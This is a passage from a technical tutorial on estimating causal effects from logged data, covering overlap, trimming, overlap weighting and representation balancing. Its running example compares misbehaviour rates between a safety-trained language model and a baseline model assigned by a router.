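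A randomised trial can show that confounding is present. *Hidden yet quantifiable* (2023) uses one to calculate a lower bound on the confounding's strength, by finding the smallest sensitivity parameter that makes the log's range of possible effects compatible with the trial. In the routing example, if a trial on the same mix of prompts found a benefit of only 0.05 points, Λ would have to be at least 2.2, ignoring sampling error. Agreement between the trial and the log would be weaker evidence that confounding is absent, since the effects of hidden factors can cancel in the average.

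## Overlap between groups of prompts when there are many features

Logging more features and adjusting for them reduces the risk of a hidden confounder. If the log records each prompt's language, topic, length and wording as well as a "sensitive" label, fewer unrecorded traits can influence both the assignment and the grade. But every extra feature also makes it easier to predict from the prompt which model answered, and overlap fails once that prediction is certain.

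### Strict overlap

The basic assumption, 0 < e(X) < 1, is enough to express the average effect in logged quantities. It is not enough to estimate the effect well. If a prompt had a 99.99% chance of reaching the safety-trained model and the baseline happened to answer it, that one response gets a weight of 10,000. Most modern estimators therefore rely on a stronger assumption, strict overlap. For some fixed η between 0 and 0.5,

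η ≤ e(X) ≤ 1 − η for every prompt

With η = 0.1, every kind of prompt has at least a 10% chance of reaching each model. D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017) show in *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates* that this condition on each kind of prompt also limits how much the two groups can differ overall.

By Bayes' theorem, if each model answered half of the prompts, the odds that a given prompt went to the safety-trained model equal the ratio of how common such prompts are in the two groups. With η = 0.1, that ratio must stay between 1/9 and 9 for every prompt. Many small differences between the groups would multiply into a larger ratio, so most of the differences must be tiny.

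The main result makes this precise for p features. Write μ₁ₖ and μ₀ₖ for the mean of feature k in the two groups. Strict overlap implies

(1/p) Σ |μ₁ₖ − μ₀ₖ| ≤ √(s × B / p)

B depends on η and the group sizes, but not on p. With equal groups it is 1/(η(1 − η)) − 4, or about 7.1 when η = 0.1. The other term, s, is the largest eigenvalue of the features' covariance matrix, taken from whichever group gives the smaller value. It is large when the features are strongly correlated. For independent yes/no features it is at most 0.25, so the average difference between the groups cannot exceed 13 percentage points with 100 features, 6 points with 500, and 1.3 points with 10,000.

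### How small differences add up

Suppose the features are independent, and each is present in 55% of the safety-trained model's prompts and 45% of the baseline's. Finding one of them in a prompt multiplies the odds that the safety-trained model answered by 0.55/0.45, or 1.22. Its absence divides the odds by the same number. For a prompt that the safety-trained model did answer, the average change in the logarithm of the odds is

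0.55 × ln(0.55/0.45) + 0.45 × ln(0.45/0.55) ≈ 0.02

This average is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the groups, and its unit is the nat. One feature is almost worthless as a clue, but independent clues add up:

| Features | Average evidence (nats) | Typical odds | Correct guesses | Prompts with e(X) between 0.1 and 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.2 | 1.2 to 1 | 62% | 100% |
| 100 | 2.0 | 7 to 1 | 84% | 52% |
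| 500 | 10.0 | 23,000 to 1 | 98.8% | 4% |

Strict overlap with η = 0.1 caps the average evidence at 1.76 nats, however many features there are, and this example exceeds the cap at 88 features. It also caps the accuracy of any classifier that guesses the model from the prompt at 90%. Both limits concern averages, so strict overlap can fail well before either is exceeded. In this example it first fails at 11 features, because a prompt that has all eleven gives odds of 9.1 to 1, above the maximum of 9 to 1.

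Strict overlap can fail with even one continuous feature. D'Amour and colleagues note that if the feature is normally distributed in both groups, strict overlap requires the two distributions to be identical, because otherwise the odds of a prompt belonging to one group rather than the other grow without limit in the tails. Ghosh and Cruz Cortés (2018), in *A Gaussian process framework for overlap and causal effect estimation*, extend the analysis to infinitely many jointly normal features. They find that either every kind of prompt possible in one group is also possible in the other, or the features separate the groups completely.

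Overlap is more plausible for real prompts than the table suggests, because their features are far from independent. A prompt that mentions a doctor probably also mentions symptoms, so the second feature adds little information. The bound accounts for this dependence through s, which can grow as fast as p when a few underlying traits explain most of the variation. In that case, the limit on the average difference needn't shrink as p grows.

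Overlap also holds if the assignment depends only on a simple summary of the prompt. In the routing example, if the router uses only the sensitivity label and then draws at random, e(X) stays between 0.1 and 0.9 even if the log contains a million other features, because those features can at most reveal the label. Researchers in medicine and economics usually have to assume that assignment works this way, but a developer can check the router's code. The assumption is much less plausible when users choose the model, because they may respond to hundreds of details of their own task.

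### True and apparent violations

Sometimes one model never gets a certain kind of prompt, however long the log is, for example because a classifier diverts every flagged request. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A tutorial for propensity score weighting methods*, call this a structural violation.

In other cases the groups overlap but appear not to. Zhang and Cai say an "observational-level positivity violation" occurs when the true probability of treatment given only the confounding parts of the text lies between ε and 1 − ε, but the estimated probability given the whole text falls outside that range for some texts. In their simulation, one hidden trait determined assignment and the groups overlapped well on it, but the estimated probabilities moved towards 0 and 1 as the number of noisy proxies for the trait increased.

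Overlap can appear to fail for two reasons. First, the propensity model may overfit by memorising which model answered each prompt in the training data. Testing on held-out data reveals this, and more data or a simpler model helps. Second, the text may contain real clues to the assignment that don't affect the grade. For example, if each model's system prompt begins with that model's name, an analyst who includes the system prompt in X can predict the assignment perfectly, even if the router chose at random. The analyst can delete the name if it has no influence on behaviour.

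Earlier replies in a conversation are harder to deal with. When a conversation stays with one model, the style of its previous replies may reveal which model is about to answer. But those replies also influence the next one, so deleting them could bring back confounding. The overlap assumption fails outright for the effect of switching models at turn six, because the log contains no conversation in which the model changed at that turn. First turns don't have this problem because no replies precede them.

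A classifier gives a quick test of how bad the situation is. Neubrander, Tierney and Volfovsky (2026), in *The Confounder Trap*, prove that if the best possible classifier guesses the treatment wrongly at a rate R, the share of documents with propensities between α and 1 − α is at most R/α. D'Amour and colleagues derive the same inequality for trimming. The error rate of any trained classifier on held-out data estimates an upper limit for R. With the 500 features above, a classifier that errs on 1.2% of prompts shows that at most 12% of them can have propensities between 0.1 and 0.9. (The true figure is 4%.)

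However, the analyst can't distinguish a true violation from redundant clues using the test alone. They also need to know how the system assigned prompts and which features could affect the grade. Deleting every feature that predicts the assignment isn't safe either, because confounders also predict it. In the routing example, the sensitivity label is the best predictor, and deleting it would leave the analyst with the misleading raw comparison.

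### Adjusting for two predicted outcomes

Adjustment doesn't require features that have no effect on the grade, so one remedy is to keep only the features that predict it. *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations* (Gui and Veitch, 2022) develops a method of this kind for a problem in which overlap seems impossible. One example is estimating whether a polite email gets a faster answer than a rude one. The email's topic may influence both its tone and the response time, so the estimate has to adjust for the text. But the text also determines whether the email is polite, so e(X) is always 0 or 1.

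Their method has two stages:

1. A language model learns to predict the outcome from the text, with separate outputs for treated and untreated documents. This gives two numbers per document, Q₁(X) and Q₀(X). A third output predicts the treatment during training, to discourage the model from discarding information about confounders.
2. A second, simpler model estimates the propensity score from those two numbers alone. The analyst then puts the predictions and the new propensity score into a doubly robust estimator.

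Words that affect the response time only by signalling politeness should drop out in the first stage. We can then compare a polite email with a rude one that has the same pair of predictions. Gui and Veitch prove that this identifies an effect of the treatment if the confounding part of the text, which remains after the first stage, doesn't determine the treatment. The effect is an average over the treated documents, with that part of the text held fixed.

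Reducing the text to two numbers also makes estimation easier. If an estimator uses only the outcome predictions, their error must shrink faster than 1/√n for its confidence intervals to be valid. With the second stage, the error only has to shrink faster than n^(−1/4). For example, when the dataset grows sixteenfold, the error has to fall by a little more than half instead of by more than three quarters.

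In a comparison of two deployed models, the treatment is the model rather than an attribute of the prompt, so the prompt need not determine the treatment. Whether overlap fails depends on how prompts reached the models. The two-number summary, Q₁(X) and Q₀(X), still works in principle. If unconfoundedness holds given X, prompts with the same two values have the same expected grades under each model, so other differences between those prompts can't bias the comparison of average grades.

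If the routing example had 500 more features that reveal the assignment almost perfectly but have no influence on the grade, a propensity model that uses every feature would give scores near 0 and 1. But the correct outcome predictions would still take only two pairs of values, 2% and 5% for sensitive prompts and 0.05% and 0.1% for ordinary ones. The propensity score given the pair is 0.9 or 0.1, which restores overlap.

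Those predictions are hard to learn. The baseline's log contains only 172 cases of misbehaviour, from which a language model would have to learn that sensitivity matters and the other 500 features don't. Even on an easier problem, in Gui and Veitch's tests with simulated outcomes, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true effect in only 57–87% of runs. Neubrander and colleagues found that the method left only 2–6% of propensities between 0.1 and 0.9 in a test on product reviews.

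The method also can't correct for a true violation of overlap. If the baseline never answered a sensitive prompt, its predicted rate on such prompts is extrapolated from ordinary ones, and might be 0.1% when the true rate is 5%. The second stage might reveal this, because sensitive prompts would have the pair of predicted rates 2% and 0.1%, which no prompt in the baseline's log shares, so their estimated propensity would be 1.

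### Trimming, overlap weights and the prompts that remain

The more common way to handle poor overlap is to give less weight to the prompts that lack it. Trimming drops every prompt with a propensity outside a range such as 0.1 to 0.9. Overlap weighting keeps all prompts but weights each response by the chance that its prompt would have gone to the other model, which is 1 − e(X) for the safety-trained model and e(X) for the baseline. These weights never exceed 1, so no single response can dominate the estimate.

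Li, Morgan and Zaslavsky (2016), in *Balancing Covariates via Propensity Score Weighting*, put both methods into one formula:

weighted effect = E[h(X) τ(X)] / E[h(X)]

Here τ(X) is the conditional effect and h(X) is the weight on each kind of prompt, so the choice of h determines the population over which the effect is averaged. Setting h(X) = 1 gives the ordinary average effect. Trimming sets h(X) to 1 inside the range and 0 outside it. Overlap weighting sets h(X) = e(X)(1 − e(X)), which is largest at e(X) = 0.5 and falls to zero as e(X) approaches 0 or 1.

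This matters a great deal for a safety intervention. Suppose the router in the routing example instead sends 99% of sensitive prompts and 20% of ordinary ones to the safety-trained model, with the same misbehaviour rates and the same 100,000 prompts. With the original 90% and 10%, h(X) is 0.09 for both kinds of prompt, so overlap weighting would leave the mix unchanged.

| Population | Share of sensitive prompts | Effect (points) | Standard error (points) |
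|---|---|---|---|
| All prompts | 20% | −0.64 | 0.31 |
| Overlap weights | 1.5% | −0.09 | 0.03 |
| Trimmed to 0.1–0.9 | 0% | −0.05 | 0.02 |

The intervention's benefit comes almost entirely from sensitive prompts. Trimming removes all of these prompts, and overlap weighting gives them almost no weight. The new estimates are at least ten times as precise, but a developer who mistook either one for the average effect would conclude that the safety training had little effect. This is likely to happen whenever a router works well, because the prompts it almost always sends to the safety-trained model are the ones it classifies as risky.

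Li and colleagues prove that overlap weights give the smallest variance of any such scheme when outcomes vary equally across all kinds of prompts. Trimming does slightly better here because grades vary much more on sensitive prompts than on ordinary ones.

Capping extreme propensities can be worse than either of the approaches it seems to compromise between, even though it keeps every prompt and nominally the original question. If the analyst replaces 0.99 with 0.9, the baseline's 200 sensitive responses each get a weight of 10 instead of 100. Sensitive prompts then make up about 2% of the baseline's weighted log and 22% of the safety-trained model's. Even with the Hájek correction, the estimate is +0.25 points, which has the wrong sign. Some methods loosen the cap or trimming range as the dataset grows, so that the bias eventually vanishes, but Liu and colleagues point out that these methods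 work only for chance violations of overlap, not structural ones.

With many features, trimming may leave very little data. In the 500-feature example, it keeps only the 4% of prompts that have between 245 and 255 of the features. Few people would choose to study that group. *Three Routes to One Answer* (2026) reports that trimming a well-known job-training dataset left only 11–16% of the units. A fixed cutoff can also discard good data. If a developer sends a random 1% of all traffic to the safety-trained model, every propensity is 0.01, and trimming at 0.1 would delete the entire log, even though the experiment is valid. Overlap weights would treat all those prompts equally and give the ordinary average effect.

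Advocates of overlap weighting see the change of population as an advantage. Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What is Overlap Weighting, How Has it Evolved*, argue that doctors most need evidence about patients who could plausibly have received either treatment. A developer deciding whether the router should send a few more borderline prompts to the safety-trained model may well want the overlap-weighted effect for the same reason. Lu and colleagues recommend tabulating the features of the weighted population before looking at any outcomes. In the example, this table would show that only 1.5% of the weighted population is sensitive. They also advise comparing the weighted effect with the ordinary average, because a large gap suggests poor overlap or effects that differ between groups.

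But *Estimating the average treatment effect under limited overlap via Polynomial Approximation* (2026) points out that policy sometimes fixes the population in advance, in which case poor overlap alone doesn't justify replacing it. A developer asking whether safety training reduced harm across its traffic is in this position.

Such a developer can keep the original question and state what the log leaves open. Suppose the router had sent every sensitive prompt to the safety-trained model. The log would still show that model's overall rate, 0.44%, and the baseline's contribution from ordinary prompts, 0.08 points. If b is the baseline's unknown misbehaviour rate on sensitive prompts, the average effect is

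0.44% − 0.08% − 0.2 × b

The effect falls from +0.36 to −19.64 percentage points as b, the rate at which the baseline would misbehave on sensitive prompts, rises from 0 to 100%. The effect is negative if b is above 1.8%, and checking this requires baseline responses to some of those prompts.

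## Representation balancing and its error bound

Trimming and overlap weights deal with poor overlap by changing how much each prompt counts, whereas representation balancing keeps every prompt and changes the features. A neural network learns to turn each prompt into a list of numbers, the representation Φ(X), in which the two groups of prompts look alike, and it predicts the grade from those numbers. This is meant to help predictions learned on one model's prompts carry over to the other's.

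The best-known version comes from *Estimating individual treatment effect* (Shalit, Johansson and Sontag, 2016). Despite the title, it estimates the conditional effect τ(x).

### The network and its training objective

The method has four parts, which train together:

1. Shared layers turn each prompt's features X into Φ(X).
2. Two separate sets of layers, called heads, predict the grade from Φ(X). One head, h₁, predicts it for the safety-trained model, and the other, h₀, for the baseline.
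3. A loss L compares each prediction with the logged grade. Each row trains only the head of the model that answered, but all rows train the shared layers.
4. A penalty measures how far apart the two groups' representations are.

Training looks for the Φ, h₁ and h₀ that minimise

(1/n) Σ wᵢ L(h(Φ(Xᵢ), Aᵢ), Yᵢ) + λ R(h) + α × distance({Φ(Xᵢ): Aᵢ = 0}, {Φ(Xᵢ): Aᵢ = 1})

h(Φ, 1) means h₁(Φ) and h(Φ, 0) means h₀(Φ). The term λR(h) is a standard penalty on complicated heads. The weights wᵢ make the two groups count equally. In the routing example, each of the safety-trained model's 26,000 responses gets a weight of 1.92 and each of the baseline's 74,000 gets 0.68. These weights correct for the difference in group size but not for the difference in the mix of prompts.

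The number α sets the trade-off between prediction accuracy and similarity between the groups. With α = 0 there is no penalty, and Shalit and colleagues call the network TARNet (Treatment-Agnostic Representation Network). With α above 0 they call it CFR (counterfactual regression). An earlier design had a single head that took both Φ(X) and A as inputs. When Φ(X) has hundreds of dimensions, A can lose its influence on that head's predictions, so the two-headed design uses a separate head for each value of A.

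After training, h₁(Φ(x)) − h₀(Φ(x)) estimates the conditional effect, and its mean over all prompts estimates the average effect. The method is therefore a form of outcome regression.

### Measuring distance and error

Shalit and colleagues measure the distance with an **integral probability metric** (IPM). It takes a family G of functions and finds the one whose average differs most between two distributions p and q:

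IPM_G(p, q) = sup over g in G of | E_p[g] − E_q[g] |

They use two families of functions for G. If G contains every function that changes by at most 1 per unit of distance, the IPM is the **Wasserstein distance**. This is the smallest average distance that the points of one group would have to move for its distribution to match the other's. In the routing example, suppose Φ(X) is just the sensitivity label, coded 0 or 1. Sensitive prompts make up 69% of one group and 3% of the other, so the Wasserstein distance is about 0.67.

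The second family gives the **maximum mean discrepancy** (MMD). It starts from a kernel k, a formula for the similarity of two points, and compares similarity within the groups with similarity between them:

MMD² = average k within group 1 + average k within group 0 − 2 × average k between the groups

With a suitable kernel, the MMD is zero only if the distributions are identical. The linear kernel that Shalit and colleagues used in their experiments compares only the groups' means, so two groups with the same mean but different spreads have a distance of zero.

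To score the estimates, they use **PEHE** (precision in estimation of heterogeneous effect), which, despite its name, is an error. It is the expected squared error of the conditional effect:

PEHE = E[ (τ̂(X) − τ(X))² ]

An estimator can get the average effect right and still have a large PEHE. If an estimator in the routing example predicts the average effect of −0.64 points for every prompt, the square root of its PEHE is about 1.2 points.

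### The bound and its proof

PEHE depends on grades that the log doesn't contain. The main theorem limits it using quantities that are mostly observable:

PEHE ≤ 2 [ ε₁ + ε₀ + B_Φ × IPM_G(p₁, p₀) − 2σ² ]

The terms are:

- ε₁ is the expected squared error of h₁ on the prompts that the safety-trained model answered, and ε₀ is that of h₀ on the baseline's prompts. Held-out rows give estimates of both.
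- p₁ and p₀ are the distributions of Φ(X) in the two groups.
- σ² is a lower limit on the random variation in the grades, which no head could predict.
- B_Φ is a constant that depends on Φ, the heads and the true outcomes.

The proof has three steps. First, the error in the estimated effect is the difference between the two heads' errors. Since (a − b)² is at most 2a² + 2b², PEHE is at most twice the sum of the heads' mean squared errors over all prompts, measured against the true misbehaviour rates.

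Second, the proof measures the errors against the grades themselves. This adds the grades' random variation, which the σ² term partly subtracts. Each head's total error has a factual part, on the prompts its own model answered, and a counterfactual part, on the prompts the other model answered.

Third, the proof bounds the counterfactual part. The expected loss of h₀ at each point is a function of the representation. We can estimate its average from the log only over the baseline's prompts, but if this function divided by B_Φ belongs to G, its average over the other group's prompts differs by at most B_Φ times the IPM. The bound therefore uses the worst case over G in place of the grades that nobody observed. If the router assigned prompts at random, the IPM is zero, and only the two heads' ordinary prediction errors remain.

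The bound gives a reason for the penalty, but it is far too loose to use as an error bar when the outcome is rare. If both heads were exactly right in the routing example, the true PEHE would be zero. Random variation in the grades would still make ε₁ about 0.014 and ε₀ about 0.002, and σ² is too small to cancel them. Even with no distance term, the bound would allow a root PEHE of 17 percentage points, while the average effect is 0.64 points. The theorem also assumes squared loss. For yes/no outcomes, Shalit and colleagues trained with log-loss, and they say the theory doesn't immediately apply to it.

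### What the bound assumes

Unconfoundedness and overlap must already hold for X. Balancing can't correct for an unlogged confounder.

The representation must also be one-to-one, so that X can be recovered from Φ(X) and no confounder in X is lost. The propensity score is then unchanged. A prompt with a 99% chance of reaching the safety-trained model has the same 99% chance given its representation. An invertible Φ therefore can't create overlap. It can only stretch some features and shrink others so that the groups are closer together. The training objective doesn't enforce invertibility, and a network that drops a confounder can bring back the bias that adjustment was meant to remove.

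Finally, B_Φ is unknown. In the Wasserstein case it depends on how sharply the true outcomes change with the covariates, which we can't determine from the log without further assumptions. It also grows with the ratio of Φ's largest stretching factor to its smallest. Suppose Φ shrinks the sensitivity label, one of several features, to a tenth of its size. The label's contribution to the distance falls from 0.67 to 0.067, but the ratio rises tenfold, so the bound may not improve.

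Squeezing a feature does help when the feature doesn't affect the grade. The loss then needn't vary with that feature, so the distance can fall without an increase in B_Φ. The case for the method is therefore strongest when many features predict the assignment but don't affect the grade.

Shalit and colleagues can't compute B_Φ for most IPMs, so they treat it as part of α. They also normalise Φ, because otherwise the network could reduce the penalty just by shrinking all the values of Φ.

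### Reweighting and missing overlap

Johansson, Shalit and colleagues (2020), in *Generalization Bounds and Representation Learning for Estimation of Potential Outcomes*, extend the theory to weighted data. For each head, their bound has the form

error on all prompts ≤ weighted error on its own model's prompts + (1 − π) × C_Φ × IPM(other group, reweighted own group)

where π is the share of prompts that the head's own model answered and C_Φ plays the role of B_Φ. If overlap holds, the right weights reduce the distance to zero without any change to Φ. In the routing example, the baseline's sensitive prompts would get a weight of about 26 and its ordinary ones about 0.3. As with inverse propensity weighting, the cost is variance. Johansson and colleagues let the network learn the weights together with Φ, with a further penalty on uneven weights. On a small network, this made the estimates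 less sensitive to an excessive α.

The bound holds even without overlap, assuming the head's loss doesn't change too abruptly between the prompts its model answered and those it never received. But without overlap, the estimates may not converge on the true effect as the log grows. If the router sent every sensitive prompt to the safety-trained model, more rows would make h₀ more accurate on ordinary prompts but leave the distance term unchanged. With overlap and some technical conditions, Johansson and colleagues prove that their method converges on the best predictor in its class.

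### The original tests

Shalit and colleagues tested TARNet and CFR on two datasets. One, IHDP, comes from the Infant Health and Development Program, a randomised trial of specialist home visits for young children. The statistician Jennifer Hill made it resemble observational data by removing the treated children with non-white mothers, which left 139 treated children and 608 controls, with 25 covariates. The outcomes are simulated, so the true effects are known. The researchers averaged their results over 1,000 draws of the outcomes.

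The Jobs dataset is about whether job training reduces unemployment. It combines a randomised trial of 297 trainees and 425 controls with 2,490 untrained people from a separate survey. The true individual effects are unknown, so the researchers used the trial to check the estimated effect on the trainees. They also calculated "policy risk", the average loss from training only the people a method predicts will benefit.

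The table gives errors on held-out data, where lower is better.

| Method | IHDP: root PEHE | IHDP: error in average effect | Jobs: policy risk | Jobs: error in effect on trainees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate linear or logistic regressions | 2.5 | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| Bayesian regression trees | 2.3 | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| Causal forest | 3.8 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.07 |
| TARNet | 0.95 | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.11 |
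| CFR with MMD | 0.78 | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.08 |
| CFR with Wasserstein | 0.76 | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.09 |

On IHDP, most of the improvement in PEHE came from the network itself, and the Wasserstein penalty cut the remaining error by a fifth. But a developer would usually want to know the average effect, and the Wasserstein penalty hardly changed the error in that estimate, while the MMD penalty slightly increased it. The likely reason is that a balancing penalty reduces variance but adds some bias. *Asymmetrical Latent Representation for Individual Treatment Effect Modeling* (2025) reports that models with low variance do better on PEHE, while those with low bias do better on the error in the average effect.

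A larger penalty doesn't always reduce error. In a version of IHDP with extra imbalance, Johansson and colleagues found that the error in the conditional effects fell until α was about 1 and rose above 2, when the penalty too tightly limited what Φ could retain about the input.

Jobs is closer to the developer's problem because its outcome is yes/no. The penalty made little difference there, and plain logistic regression estimated the effect on trainees about as well as CFR. The standard errors in that column are 0.03 to 0.04, too large to rank the methods reliably. Shalit and colleagues suggest that CFR gained less because they could evaluate it only on the randomised part of the data, where the groups are already balanced. Johansson and colleagues add that experts had hand-picked the Jobs covariates, leaving few irrelevant features for the penalty to suppress.

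Later work gives reasons to discount the IHDP results. *Doing Great at Estimating CATE?* (Curth and van der Schaar, 2021) argues that built-in characteristics of IHDP and another popular benchmark favour some algorithms over others, and that researchers rarely acknowledge this. For example, the effect in the IHDP simulation is non-linear by construction, which puts linear methods at a disadvantage.

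Johansson and colleagues write that IHDP is small, prone to overfitting because the field keeps reusing it, and only one example of the problems a method might face. Its overlap also fails by design, because Hill removed children by race and then left race out of the covariates. The many repetitions don't help much with this, since they don't vary the assignment. *B-SLIM* (2026), which still uses the benchmark, notes that all 100 datasets in its version have the same covariates and treatment assignments, with only the outcomes redrawn. A small standard error on IHDP is therefore little evidence of how a method would do with a different assignment process, let alone with prompts.

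### Overlapping instead of identical representations

CFR pushes the two groups towards the same distribution. This is stricter than the overlap that adjustment requires, which allows a kind of prompt to be much more common in one group than in the other. Zhang, Bellot and van der Schaar (2020) argue in *Learning Overlapping Representations for the Estimation of Individualized Treatment Effects* that making the distributions match can destroy useful information, because the features that drive assignment often predict the outcome too.

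Two simulated populations illustrate this. The treated and control groups share a substantial range of values in the first population but barely overlap in the second. Both the Wasserstein distance and the MMD are smaller for the second, so a penalty based on either would favour the population with less overlap.

Their alternative, DKLITE, replaces the distance with a measure of the model's uncertainty. Each head is a Bayesian linear regression on Φ(X), so every prediction comes with a variance. The baseline head's variance is high when a prompt's representation is unlike those of the prompts the baseline answered. Training penalises each head's variance on the other group's prompts, which draws their representations towards those the head was fitted to, without forcing the groups to have the same proportions. A second penalty discourages the loss of information by making a decoder network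 reconstruct X from Φ(X).

DKLITE's root PEHE on held-out IHDP data was 0.65, compared with 0.76 for CFR, and its policy risk on Jobs was 0.14, compared with 0.21. Both penalties contributed to the IHDP result. The error was 1.95 with neither penalty, 1.24 with only the variance penalty, and 1.28 with only the reconstruction penalty. These results share the weaknesses of the benchmarks. Low variance also doesn't prove accuracy, because the network can produce low variance for unfamiliar prompts by mapping them onto familiar ones that get different grades.

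Zhang and colleagues also prove a bound in which the mismatch between the groups multiplies the prediction error on observed outcomes. They conclude that mismatch matters less as more data reduces that error. This conclusion is less reassuring for sampled responses, because the error includes the randomness of the grades, so it never reaches zero.

### Choosing the penalty

Analysts usually tune a setting like α by testing predictions on held-out data. Here that would test only the factual predictions, but the penalty is meant to improve the counterfactual ones. To choose among values of α from 0.00001 to 1,000, Shalit and colleagues needed a substitute for the missing outcomes. For IHDP, they paired each child with the most similar child in the other group and treated the difference between the two outcomes as the true effect. For Jobs, they used policy risk, which requires a randomised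 subset.

Pairing works poorly for rare behaviours. An analyst might pair a sensitive prompt given to the safety-trained model with a similar one given to the baseline. Both responses are acceptable in 93% of such pairs, so the apparent effect is zero. In nearly all the other pairs, the apparent effect is +100 or −100 points. The true effect is −3 points, so the analyst would need a very large number of pairs to tell a good α from a bad one.

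Liang and Zhang (2026), in *Causal Representation Learning with Optimal Compression under Complex Treatments*, propose choosing α by minimising an estimated upper bound on the error:

bound(α) = min over networks of [ loss + α × imbalance ] + complexity(α)

The last term represents the risk of overfitting, which they argue falls as a stronger penalty restricts the network. Without this term, the minimum would always be at α = 0, because adding a penalty cannot reduce the first part. They prove that the chosen α approaches the one that minimises the bound in the whole population.

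But the α that minimises the bound may not minimise the true error. Liang and Zhang acknowledge that the right ratio between loss and imbalance depends on constants that can't be identified from the data. They also state that the inequality holds only when α is sufficiently large. The minimum depends on the same constants, so an analyst can't confirm that the chosen α is large enough. The complexity term typically shrinks as the dataset grows, and the selected α may shrink with it.

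In their simulations with four treatments, three ways of measuring imbalance each reduced PEHE from 0.80 to between 0.71 and 0.73, but they worked best at different values of α (0.1, 0.5 and 5). With 20 treatments, the method that balances every pair of groups had an error above 1.3 at α = 5, while the other two stayed near 1.0. A developer comparing two models has only one pair to balance, so avoids that problem.

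Other recent work leaves the question open. *Risk-Calibrated Balancing for High-Dimensional Causal Extrapolation* (2026) selects a balancing penalty by its estimated risk, but for weights on fixed features, not for a learned Φ. *Multiple Treatments Causal Effects Estimation with Task Embeddings and Balanced Representation Learning* (2025) cautions that the best α in simulations may not be the best for real data. It re-estimates the effects of marketing promotions with α at 0.5 and at 1.0 and reaches the same qualitative conclusions. A developer can do the same over a wider range, starting from 0. If the sign of the estimate depends on α, the log alone isn't enough to tell whether the intervention helped.

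### Applying the method to prompts

To compare two deployed models, a pretrained language model could first turn each prompt and its context into an embedding, a vector of perhaps a few thousand numbers. Φ would be a few trainable layers on top. The head h₁ would predict the probability that the safety-trained model misbehaves, and h₀ would do the same for the baseline. The penalty would be the Wasserstein distance or MMD between the representations of the prompts that reached each model. Johansson and colleagues note that estimating the Wasserstein distance takes more data as the number of dimensions grows, while estimating the MMD does not. This favours the MMD here.

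The theory treats covariates as vectors, so it applies from the embedding onwards, and unconfoundedness must hold given the embedding. If a phrase affected the router's decision but the embedding barely encodes it, the phrase can become a hidden confounder before balancing starts.

Rare behaviours cause a problem during training. The network learns from small batches of rows, and in the routing example a batch of 500 would contain fewer than three cases of misbehaviour on average. Every batch contains hundreds of prompts from which to compute the distance, so the penalty gives a steadier signal than the grades. Even with a moderate α, the penalty may therefore influence Φ more than the grades do. Oversampling the bad responses would help, if the analyst then corrects the predicted rates for the oversampling.

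If the router logged its probabilities, the analyst can also use the two heads as Q₁ and Q₀ in the doubly robust estimator, which stays consistent even if the balancing distorted the predictions.

A low distance means that the functions in G can barely distinguish the two groups of representations. Even identical distributions give a distance above zero in a finite sample, so the analyst can judge what counts as low by randomly shuffling the model labels and recomputing the distance.

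A low distance doesn't establish overlap. Suppose only 2% of 100,000 prompts are sensitive and the router sends all of them to the safety-trained model, along with half of the ordinary ones. Sensitive prompts then make up 3.9% of the safety-trained model's prompts and none of the baseline's, so the Wasserstein distance on the sensitivity label is 0.039, compared with 0.67 in the original example. Yet the developer can answer their question from the original log but not from this one, because it contains no baseline responses to sensitive prompts.

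A low distance also doesn't show that Φ kept the information the adjustment needs. *Balance-Guided Forest for Causal Effect Estimation* (2026) makes the general point that a useful representation must control both what it omits and its measured imbalance. If Φ maps every prompt to the same point, the distance is exactly zero, but the heads can predict only each model's overall misbehaviour rate, so the estimate is the same as the misleading raw comparison.

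## How balancing can remove the information that adjustment needs

A constant representation loses all information about a confounder, but losing only part of it can also reverse the sign of an estimate. Comparing three versions of Φ(X) in the routing example shows this. The exact flag marks every sensitive prompt and no ordinary ones. The blurred flag marks a random 80% of the sensitive prompts and a random 5% of the ordinary ones. The constant gives every prompt the same value.

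### Better balance, worse estimate

With the blurred flag, the log looks like this:

| Prompts | Model that answers | Sensitive | Ordinary | Expected cases | Misbehaviour rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked | Safety-trained | 14,400 | 400 | 288.2 | 1.947% |
| Marked | Baseline | 1,600 | 3,600 | 83.6 | 1.608% |
| Unmarked | Safety-trained | 3,600 | 7,600 | 75.8 | 0.677% |
| Unmarked | Baseline | 400 | 68,400 | 88.4 | 0.128% |

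The flag marks 20,000 of the 100,000 prompts, so standardisation gives

safety-trained: 0.2 × 1.947% + 0.8 × 0.677% = 0.93%

baseline: 0.2 × 1.608% + 0.8 × 0.128% = 0.42%

The estimated effect is +0.51 points, although the true effect is −0.64.

| Representation | Share marked, safety-trained | Share marked, baseline | Difference (points) | Estimated effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact flag | 69.2% | 2.7% | 66.5 | −0.64 |
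| Blurred flag | 56.9% | 7.0% | 49.9 | +0.51 |
| Constant | n/a | n/a | 0 | +1.17 |

The estimate gets worse as the balance improves. Adjusting for the blurred flag fails because prompts with the same flag value are no longer comparable between the two models. Among unflagged prompts, 32% of those the safety-trained model answered are sensitive, compared with 0.6% of those the baseline answered.

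Even a flag that marks 99% of sensitive prompts and 1% of ordinary ones gives an estimate of −0.36 points, which understates the benefit by almost half. The baseline answered so few sensitive prompts that 720 wrongly marked ordinary prompts are enough to dilute them.

The training objective can still favour the constant. Because misbehaviour is rare, knowing the exact flag lowers the squared prediction loss by only about 0.00007 (with both groups counted equally). With the flag coded as 0 or 1, discarding it lowers the Wasserstein distance by 0.665, so the constant has the better total score when the penalty weight α is above about 0.0001. With log-loss, the threshold is about 0.006. Both thresholds are well within the range that Shalit and colleagues searched.

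A good balance score is therefore reassuring only if it covers the right features. In a simulation from *Does Predictive Performance Translate to Causal Performance?* (2026), four hidden variables determined the confounding, and the analyst saw only non-linear transformations of them. Balance on the hidden variables closely tracked the error in the estimated average effect, but balance on the visible features predicted it only weakly. One method had good balance on the visible features and still had a large error. *Cross-Balancing for Data-Informed Design and Efficient Analysis of Observational Studies* (2025) suggests that a more useful target is the prognostic score, the expected outcome given the covariates, because imbalance in that score can directly bias the estimate.

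### Two kinds of loss

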